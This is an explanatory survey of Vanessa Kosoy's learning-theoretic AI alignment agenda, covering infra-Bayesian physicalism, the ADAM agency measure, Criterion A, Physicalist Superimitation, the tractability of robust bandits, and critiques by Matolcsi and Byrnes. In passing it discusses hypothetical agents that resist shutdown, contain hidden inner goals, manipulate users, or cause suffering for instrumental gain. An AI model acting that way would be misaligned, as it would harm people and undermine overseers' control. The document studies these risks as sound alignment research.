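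In general, such an agent behaves as if running more computations could never make things worse, which is called the monotonicity principle. The worst possible outcome is then the destruction of everything. For a selfish agent, it is the agent's own death, which is a bad property in a machine that people may want to shut down.

Matolcsi considered this a fatal flaw, because people do think some lives are worse than nothing. He would rather face an AI that kills everybody to make paperclips than one that cannot conceive of anything worse than non-existence. Kosoy initially replied that the reachable universe is probably finite, so a region filled with torment takes up space that the agent could have filled with something good. Kosoy and Appel likewise thought an AI with a user's values would rarely have a reason to create bad worlds. They noted, however, that an AI serving several users might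 build each a separate world, and one user's world could contain atrocities against another.

The opportunity-cost reply fails whenever suffering is useful. In Matolcsi's example, an agent forces humanity into labour camps so that it can launch its space probes slightly sooner, reach a bigger share of the universe and eventually fill it with more happy computations. Such an agent might also build a torture chamber because it values the experience of rescuing someone from one. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue with the framework".

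*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, wrote up from her mathematics, proposes a repair. It starts with a condition on beliefs about which computations are running. If a belief allows a set $\alpha$, it must also allow any list in $\alpha$ to be the correct one. An agent therefore cannot be certain that $7\times 9=63$ unless the universe has computed it somewhere. The condition does not force the agent to suspect that every computation might be running.

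A new "conservative" bridge transform produces beliefs of this kind. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities from the old transform in which the universe runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires. It then adds back whatever the condition requires. The agent can now conclude that a program is not running. If nothing in its hypothesis requires the torment to run when it refuses the ice cream, it expects a loss of 1 for refusing and 10 for accepting, so it refuses.

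This answers the part of Matolcsi's objection that concerns which values an IBP agent can hold, but it does not show that the agent can still learn. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only these extreme possibilities. They expected this to damage learning, because more information would no longer always narrow the agent's beliefs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and the agent knows nothing about how the output relates to physics. The conservative transform concludes that the program is not running. If the hypothesis then also specifies the output, the transform concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

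Encouragingly, Ogren reports that mixtures and intersections of valid beliefs are again valid, and that applying the new transform a second time changes nothing. But nobody had yet defined regret for physicalist agents, let alone proved a bound on it, and Ogren called this the biggest remaining gap in the theory. Gergely Szűcs, who used the earlier version for *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), described the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

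### A number for agency

An AI meant to serve someone must recognise that person as an agent and work out their goals. This is hard because every policy, even a rock's, perfectly maximises some utility function, namely one that rewards doing exactly what the policy does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used similar reasoning to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's goals.

Kosoy disagrees, and the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) is her attempt to exclude such contrived goals. For a policy $\pi$, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines it as

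$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Bigl(\;\min_{\pi'\,:\,E_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,E_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Bigr).$$

Here $U$ is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1, $M$ is a universal Turing machine, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior for $M$. $K$ is the length of the shortest description, as before. The first term is the length of the shortest program that achieves $U$ at least as well as $\pi$, judged by that prior. The second is the number of bits needed to describe $U$ and the prior together. The supremum is the largest difference between the two terms over all interpretations of $\pi$.

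Suppose 200 bits are enough to describe a goal and a prior, and no program shorter than 10,000 bits achieves that goal as well as $\pi$ does. Then $\pi$ scores at least 9,800. A contrived goal, such as doing exactly what $\pi$ does, doesn't give a high score. If $\pi$ takes 10,000 bits to describe, the first term is 10,000, because only $\pi$ fully achieves the goal. But the description of the goal has to contain $\pi$, so the second term is also about 10,000 and the difference is close to zero.

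A computable policy cannot score much more than its own description length, because the policy itself counts among those that do at least as well. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI's score is infinite. Changing the universal machine used to measure complexity changes any score by at most a constant, whereas an older intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter depends heavily on the choice of machine, and on a fixed reward.

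The upper limit also means that a short program would get a low score even if it pursued a simple goal extremely well by searching through plans for an astronomically long time. When a reader pointed out this flaw, Kosoy agreed and said it was why she regarded the formula as a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length.

Several basic questions are open. Kosoy conjectures that programs that generate policies by coin toss produce little agency on average, because random bits lengthen a policy without making it purposeful. Describing a machine with $n$ internal states takes on the order of $n\log n$ bits, but nobody knows whether its score can grow even in proportion to $n$. It is also unclear whether two similar definitions of ADAM are equivalent to this one.

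The most important question for alignment is whether a high score determines the goal. Kosoy conjectured that it nearly does in the ideal case, but the conjecture is false as stated. Under the conjecture, if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions under the same prior, then around any given history each function is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. But suppose we change the utility of everything that follows an action the policy never chooses to zero. This only makes the action worse, so the policy is still optimal even though the utility function has changed.

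Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture may hold. The counterexample still raises a practical problem, because an optimal agent's behaviour may reveal very little about how it ranks outcomes it never brings about. An AI more capable than its user will have options the user never had, and may need this information about the user.

### Criterion A

Kosoy proposes an informal definition on which an AI is aligned to the extent that it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, with the expectation taken over the user's beliefs. She calls this definition Criterion A.

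The criterion uses the user's beliefs as the AI's starting point, before it looks at the evidence, so the AI can still correct them when they are wrong, as people's beliefs often are. Suppose a user thinks a drug works with probability 0.7, and the AI has a test that is right 90% of the time. If the test is negative, the AI lowers the probability to about 0.21 and looks for another drug.

Kosoy argues that a user choosing which AI to run can judge the candidates only by the user's own beliefs and values, and that by this standard an AI that satisfies the criterion is the rational choice. Nobody can use the true beliefs instead without already knowing which beliefs are true. The choice of beliefs matters most where evidence cannot settle the question in time. Kappa, for example, observes exactly what its user observes but goes wrong because its prior strongly favours a simulation hypothesis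 that the user would dismiss.

The criterion is less convincing when the user is badly wrong about something irreversible. If the user is almost certain that a poison is harmless, and the only way to find out is to drink it, an AI may serve the drink and still count as aligned, because the user, with those beliefs, would have approved.

Kosoy calls the part about utility axiological alignment, which is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. She calls the part about beliefs epistemic alignment and argues that it implies inner alignment, meaning that training does not produce a hidden agent with its own goals. In her view, such an agent would have to enter through a hypothesis the user would not have endorsed.

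### Physicalist Superimitation

Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) is Kosoy's sketch of an AI that might satisfy Criterion A. She first called it PreDCA, and its current name is Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals significantly better. PSI has no complete mathematical definition, no algorithm and no proof of alignment. Kosoy plans to turn it first into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions and then into something more practical.

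For every hypothesis about the universe, the AI would start by finding the agents in it, using IBP to identify the computations that the universe runs and ADAM to determine which of them are agents. This is meant to avoid having to define where a person ends. Someone who attaches sensors to a user's muscles has to decide whether the user's outputs are muscle movements, nerve signals or thoughts, and the AI might end up caring about the sensors. If the AI can identify the user as a program, it also has access to what the user would do in situations that never arise.

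Next, the AI would identify the user among those agents. Kosoy suggests starting it in a room where the user can read its screen and it can watch the user through a camera. The user and the AI would then influence each other quickly and directly, which distinguishes the user from other agents. The threshold for agency has to be high enough that the AI doesn't mistake a fly in the room for the user. The AI would infer goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by making the user easier to please. It would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

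The AI would then infer the user's utility function under each remaining hypothesis. It would choose the policy with the highest expected utility across these hypotheses, using the utility function of the user identified under each one. A more elaborate version also infers each possible user's beliefs and has the possible users bargain over the policy.

Inferring the user's goals would not by itself make the AI better than the user at achieving them. Presumably the AI could infer the goals exactly only if the user were a perfect agent, and then it could not improve on the user's actions. If the user is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals could cancel out the gain from pursuing them more skilfully. Kosoy prefers to solve this by giving the AI faster hardware, so that it can run computations the user cannot.

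PSI relies on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture for its beliefs to match the user's. The conjecture is that if two IBP agents inhabit the same universe, begin with similar priors and see mostly the same evidence, they will end up with similar beliefs. Agents like AIXI need not agree. If Alice is powerful and Bob is not, somebody has more reason to simulate Alice's experience than Bob's, so Alice should take the possibility that she is in a simulation more seriously than Bob does. But a convincing simulation of Alice's surroundings has to include Bob, and if Bob is an IBP agent, he counts that simulated Bob as himself. Both should then consider it about equally likely that they are in a simulation.

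A simulator might need only a crude copy of Bob, which the real Bob would not recognise as himself. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be good enough to fool Alice, and that PSI's method of detecting agents could be made to accept crude copies too. A more basic problem is that IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs, so "end up with similar beliefs" does not yet have an exact meaning. It is also unclear whether people are IBP agents.

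### Do people have a utility function?

PSI assumes that the user has a utility function to infer. Behavioural economists have documented many ways people's choices are inconsistent, and some critics conclude that people have no utility function. Kosoy doubts that much of this research would replicate. She also points out that people often try to correct an irrational habit once they learn about it, which suggests that the habit comes from limited time, information or thinking power rather than from what they want.

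Kosoy also replies that the objection undermines the whole question, because calling an AI "aligned" or "good" already assumes that people have values for it to match. Those values may be approximate. The sun's centre of mass also has no exact location, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still use it. Some people seem to consist of several competing agents, or have preferences that change over time. Kosoy wants to understand the simple model first and extend it only if it proves inadequate for such cases.

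This second reply shows only that talk of alignment presupposes values of some kind. PSI also requires that a single utility function approximates those values well, that a procedure can recover this function from the user, considered as a program, and that the recovered function remains acceptable when something much more powerful than the user maximises it.

Matolcsi doubts all of this. He is not convinced that his own wishes extend to a coherent utility function, and he distrusts any AI that maximises one. He worries about discoveries nobody has anticipated. For example, an AI might conclude that after the universe has burnt out, random fluctuations will produce isolated conscious minds, and that their welfare outweighs everything on Earth. Matolcsi would want the AI to report the finding, explain why it might matter and let people decide. He therefore prefers research on corrigible AIs,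 which accept correction from people, and would feel safer with an AI whose goals were fairly short-term and local.

Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise and therefore hard to build, although she thinks weak versions may be feasible. She accepts that her answers to particular cosmological puzzles could be wrong, and expects mathematics to resolve such questions better than philosophical argument. Matolcsi doesn't expect anyone to understand enough of these questions to make it safe to switch on such an AI. A proof that covered unforeseen discoveries would answer his objection, but it would need exact definitions of agent, user and belief, which PSI still lacks.

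## Computational feasibility and the dispute over tractability

Even exact definitions would not be enough if no computer could run the agents they describe, or good approximations of them. Whether an efficient algorithm exists is a mathematical question, and the agenda has produced partial answers since 2025. Critics also ask whether researchers can finish the theory before somebody builds a dangerous AI without it. That depends on the number of researchers, how fast they work and what the first such AI is like.

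### Traps and passwords

Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Traps make planning infeasible in this sense. When two environments reward opposite irreversible choices, no learner can have low regret in both. An agent might instead aim to do well on average under its prior, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that merely approximating the best such policy is NP-hard, even with only a few simple hypotheses. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time.

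Other agents make traps more common because they remember. Somebody who cheats a partner can't return to the situation before the partner knew.

Kosoy has proved a regret bound that holds in environments with traps if a human helps the AI. The human and the AI can take the same actions, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. The bound requires that the human never enters a trap and at least sometimes chooses the best action. The AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the human could take, and it hands over fewer decisions as it learns. This works only where people already recognise the traps, and a superintelligence may well encounter some that they don't. Kosoy has also suggested starting from a few actions known to be safe and using them to discover others.

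In the password game, an agent loses a lot of time even though the environment is simple to describe and has no traps. Kosoy thinks the problem is the standard learning theorists use to judge agents, because the password is random and no amount of intelligence could infer it. She proposes to separate the structured information in an environment from the random information, and to expect a learner to acquire only the structured part quickly. She has suggested what a regret bound based on this distinction might look like but has not proved one.

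### A prior that a computer could use

The number of possible states is a problem even in worlds without traps or passwords. Thirty objects with ten possible states each have $10^{30}$ joint states, and standard methods need time and data that grow with that number. A practical learner has to exploit structure, such as the fact that distant objects hardly affect each other or that some processes are much slower than others.

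Kosoy's name for what is missing is a frugal universal prior. It should satisfy four conditions:

- It gives more probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
- If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound.

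AIXI's prior meets the first two conditions and fails the others. Priors over small worlds, with a short list of states, do the reverse.

Such a prior would need a language for writing hypotheses, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names three candidates. Compositional polytope-MDPs build large worlds from small ones, either placing them side by side without interaction or arranging them in a hierarchy of time scales. The optimal policy takes polynomial time to compute, but Kosoy left regret bounds for future work. String machines build automata from diagrams used in category theory. Unrestricted string machines can express any program, so the task is to restrict them without making them too weak. Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with infradistributions, but technical difficulties have prevented a complete definition of the version that looks most natural for describing environments.

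Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning already uses something like a frugal universal prior, in which case a theory of deep learning might reveal it. She gives this route low priority because many academics already work on it and because a breakthrough could make AI much more capable. The choice is understandable, but it means the agenda includes little about the systems that companies are building.

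### Learning rules and repetitive sequences

One way to learn a complicated world is to build a model part by part, which requires a definition of a good partial model. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) studies a definition in which each hypothesis lists the outcomes that are possible in each situation. The laws of physics, for example, limit where a car can be a second from now, but they don't determine what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set of outcomes, and its prediction is correct if the set includes what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis excludes.

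For any class of such rules, the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over $N$ predictions is bounded by a constant, grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, or grows in proportion to $N$. Even a small class can require many mistakes to learn. Kosoy gives an example with $n$ questions, where the answer to one is always 1 and the others may be 0 or 1. A learner that doesn't know which question always has the answer 1 can be forced into $n-1$ mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis gives a single answer, about $\log_2 n$ mistakes are enough for $n$ hypotheses, which for $n=1{,}000$ is about 10 mistakes instead of 999.

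The results assume that one of the rules is true and put no limit on computing time. In a post introducing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy reports that her attempts to get efficient algorithms for learning part by part "haven't produced much so far" and that she is more optimistic about other approaches.

Kosoy's work on sequence prediction has produced efficient algorithms. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) replaces it with measures of how repetitive a sequence is. One of them uses LZ77, a compression method that cuts a sequence into pieces, each either the longest stretch that has already occurred or a new symbol. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and chooses the symbol that most often followed. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of those occurrences were followed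 by a different symbol from the correct one, and the algorithm ignores them for the rest of the piece. It therefore makes at most $m(1+\log_2 n)$ mistakes on a sequence of length $n$ with $m$ pieces.

The Fibonacci word is a good example. It is built from a series of strings that starts with 0 and 01, where each later string joins the previous two: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but its first million symbols divide into only 29 pieces, so the algorithm makes fewer than 610 mistakes on them. The algorithm also needs little memory, because it stores the list of pieces instead of the sequence.

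In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), Kosoy extends the approach to sequences made by interleaving other sequences. Its most general algorithm runs in polynomial time and makes few mistakes, but she found no useful limit on its memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) allows fewer ways of interleaving, which restores low memory use and nearly linear running time for highly structured sequences. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

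These measures look like steps towards a frugal prior, since they favour simple descriptions and have efficient learners. This connection is an inference, as Kosoy's stated motivation for the series is the general problem of prediction. The task is also much easier than an agent's, because the sequences are deterministic and the predictor's guesses don't affect what comes next, so it can't fall into a trap.

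### A robust learner that runs in polynomial time

The regret bounds for robust bandits from 2025 put no limit on computing time. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a family of robust bandits with an efficient learner. An arm $x$ and an outcome $y$ are points in two balls, possibly of many dimensions, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations

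$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

that the average outcome must satisfy for the chosen arm. The adversary may use any distribution whose average does so. The solutions must also cut through the ball of outcomes at a sufficient angle, as in Kosoy's earlier bound.

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret grows no faster than $T^{p}$ for some fixed $p<1$. Without the condition on regret, a slow algorithm could qualify by delaying its long calculations until it had collected so much data that their running time was polynomial in the amount of data.

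Their simpler algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible. It divides the $T$ rounds into blocks of $n$ and plays a single arm throughout each block. If the ellipsoid allows no outcome at all for some arm, the algorithm tries that arm to find out more. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case. After each block, it expands the ellipsoid if necessary to include the average outcome it observed.

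Each expansion increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about $\log n$ of them. A block that leads to an expansion may lose up to about $n$ points. In the other blocks, of which there are about $T/n$, the loss is about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is about

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$ and then grows like $T^{2/3}$.

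The learner can do better by ending a bad block early. The improved algorithm also considers outcomes outside the ellipsoid, but penalizes them so that they count less in the worst case. After every round, it recalculates the penalty for the observed average and ends the block if the penalty is too large. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over 10,000 rounds falls from 464 to 100.

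Choosing an arm is the hard part of the computation, because the learner must find the arm that maximises a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. That leaves a single maximisation with a few quadratic constraints, which an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves in polynomial time to any required accuracy.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. Three such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), and allowing equations that multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown hypothesis together. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

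The simplex is a particularly discouraging case because the possible probabilities for any finite list of outcomes form one. Since these problems are NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of them unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. There could still be algorithms that work on most problems met in practice, or that exploit further structure.

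### Matolcsi's case against the agenda

Matolcsi's objection to monotonicity was part of a wider critique he wrote in 2023 after studying the theory for three and a half months. He accepted that an ideal can be easier to understand than the systems that approximate it. For example, nobody can work out how a chess champion will play by examining the champion's neurons. But champions and chess programs both roughly approximate perfect play, and a mathematician can prove that perfect play never loses to a simple four-move checkmate.

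He doubted that the first dangerous AIs would be close enough to an ideal agent for this to help. He imagined them as roughly as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, with an immense ability to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals, learned from evidence and perhaps even prepared for the worst case. But knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would hardly have helped British generals predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

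The comparison is weaker for a designer than for a general, because nobody chose the principles on which Napoleon's mind worked. Matolcsi considered this reply. As he understood it, Kosoy hoped that people would build the first transformative AI on principles they understood, or would learn enough about deep learning to see what ideal it approximates. He expected opaque training methods to produce transformative AI first.

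In an exchange with the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, Kosoy argued that a reinforcement learning algorithm only counts as reasonable if its regret vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep learning, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret falls. If so, the theory describes real systems more closely than the Napoleon comparison suggests. But we may learn very little from a guarantee in the limit about an AI at the moment it becomes dangerous, which is when Matolcsi needs the approximation to be good.

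Matolcsi also complained that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but hardly any useful proven results about infra-Bayesian agents that could not also be proved for AIXI. He didn't blame Kosoy, since the problems were hard and essentially two people had worked on them for a few years. The formalism discouraged others from joining. He reported that, by Kosoy's count, only three people fully understood the original series of posts, and he struggled greatly with even toy calculations in physicalism. He advised newcomers to try the problems in their own way before reading Kosoy's approach. He also warned that mathematicians might choose the agenda because it suited their training, as he had.

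Matolcsi hoped somebody would check the theory's progress after a year or two. The complaint about results is now much weaker. Kosoy, alone and with Appel, has proved regret bounds for learners whose hypotheses only partly describe the world, and there is now a polynomial-time algorithm for one family of these problems. However, the bounds still don't cover an agent with a single life in a world full of traps, which Matolcsi considered the most serious problem with AIXI.

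Parts of the formalism are now easier to learn. The bandit papers need credal sets but little of the original mathematics, and newcomers can read Gelb's introduction or experiment with the implementation by Aryal and colleagues. Physicalism is no simpler, because fixing the monotonicity problem added a condition on beliefs and a transform. None of these results concerns a system anyone would deploy, so the doubt about whether real AI will resemble an ideal agent remains as it was in 2023.

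### Byrnes on where to start

Byrnes says Kosoy starts from desiderata, the properties that would make an AI safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably have them. Many other researchers start from algorithms that somebody might build and try to make those safe. Byrnes thinks the two approaches differ less than they appear to.

Kosoy generally treats an AI as something close to a Bayesian reasoner, which spreads probability over hypotheses and updates it. One critic objected that common methods such as deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, don't look Bayesian at all. Kosoy replied that she makes no strong claim about what happens inside an algorithm. Any algorithm can be judged by its regret relative to a prior, and simple Q-learning certainly meets that standard. This answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but nobody can yet prove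 much about deep Q-learning.

Byrnes also suspected that infra-Bayesianism might be computationally intractable. He preferred prediction markets, in which each trader bets only on the things it knows about, partly because he thought them closer to how the brain models the world. Kosoy saw no reason to expect markets to be more tractable, and pointed out that they make forecasts, while an agent has to act. A later algorithm by Appel and Kosoy gets its forecasts from a simulated betting market, which shows that prediction markets and infra-Bayesianism are compatible. Kosoy and Pathak's tractable case shows that infra-Bayesian learning can be efficient, but similar cases are computationally hard, and these support Byrnes's concern.

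Starting from desiderata also means making assumptions that are too generous at first. Kosoy makes as many simplifying assumptions as necessary while keeping some of the core difficulty, solves that version, and then removes assumptions. In one early model of an AI learning from a human, the best action had to be the one the human was most likely to take. The later bound for traps required only that the human sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap. Each step is progress, but the method doesn't show how many steps remain.

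### More researchers, or AI that proves theorems

Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to one programme helps little. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disputes that this applies to its own programme and lists 18 research directions, many of which people could pursue in parallel. In 2023 Kosoy thought progress had been good for the hours invested, although most of the work lay ahead.

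The record since then partly supports her. Appel and Kosoy's decision-estimation theory went further than one of the listed problems required. Kosoy and Pathak took up another, the computational complexity of learning in robust bandits, more than three years after she listed it. Kosoy has also added links to a first study of string machines with restricted power and to "infra-Bayesian haggling", a new approach to how learning agents might reach outcomes that benefit them all. Cataltepe's joint paper shows that a mentorship of a few months can produce publishable work. But Kosoy is an author of most of the main theorems, which suggests that the programme still depends heavily on her.

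AI may now ease the shortage of researchers. Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with OpenAI's GPT models helping to find relevant literature. They then gave GPT 6 Astra their notes, and it improved the bound to $\sqrt T$. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendices over many rounds of feedback. For the first stringological paper, Kosoy supplied the algorithms and proof outlines, and Gemini and Claude wrote most of the text outside the introduction, including proof details missing from her notes.

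No source measures how much time this saved, so its effect on the whole agenda can only be inferred. AI should help most where a problem already has an exact statement, such as whether the trade-off in sequence prediction is avoidable or how much agency a machine with $n$ states can have. It could also expose false conjectures before people build on them. It is less clear that AI can supply the right definition of a user or judge whether a proposed definition of alignment captures what people want, because a proof checker cannot test whether a definition is the right one. A small group's main shortage may therefore shift from people who can prove theorems to people who can decide which theorems would matter.

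One reviewer of the agenda argued that plans to automate alignment research require somebody to work out what the automated researchers should do, and that they could work on Kosoy's problems. Even if AI models speed up the proofs, the work may not be finished in time, because companies can use the same models to speed up the development of more capable AI.
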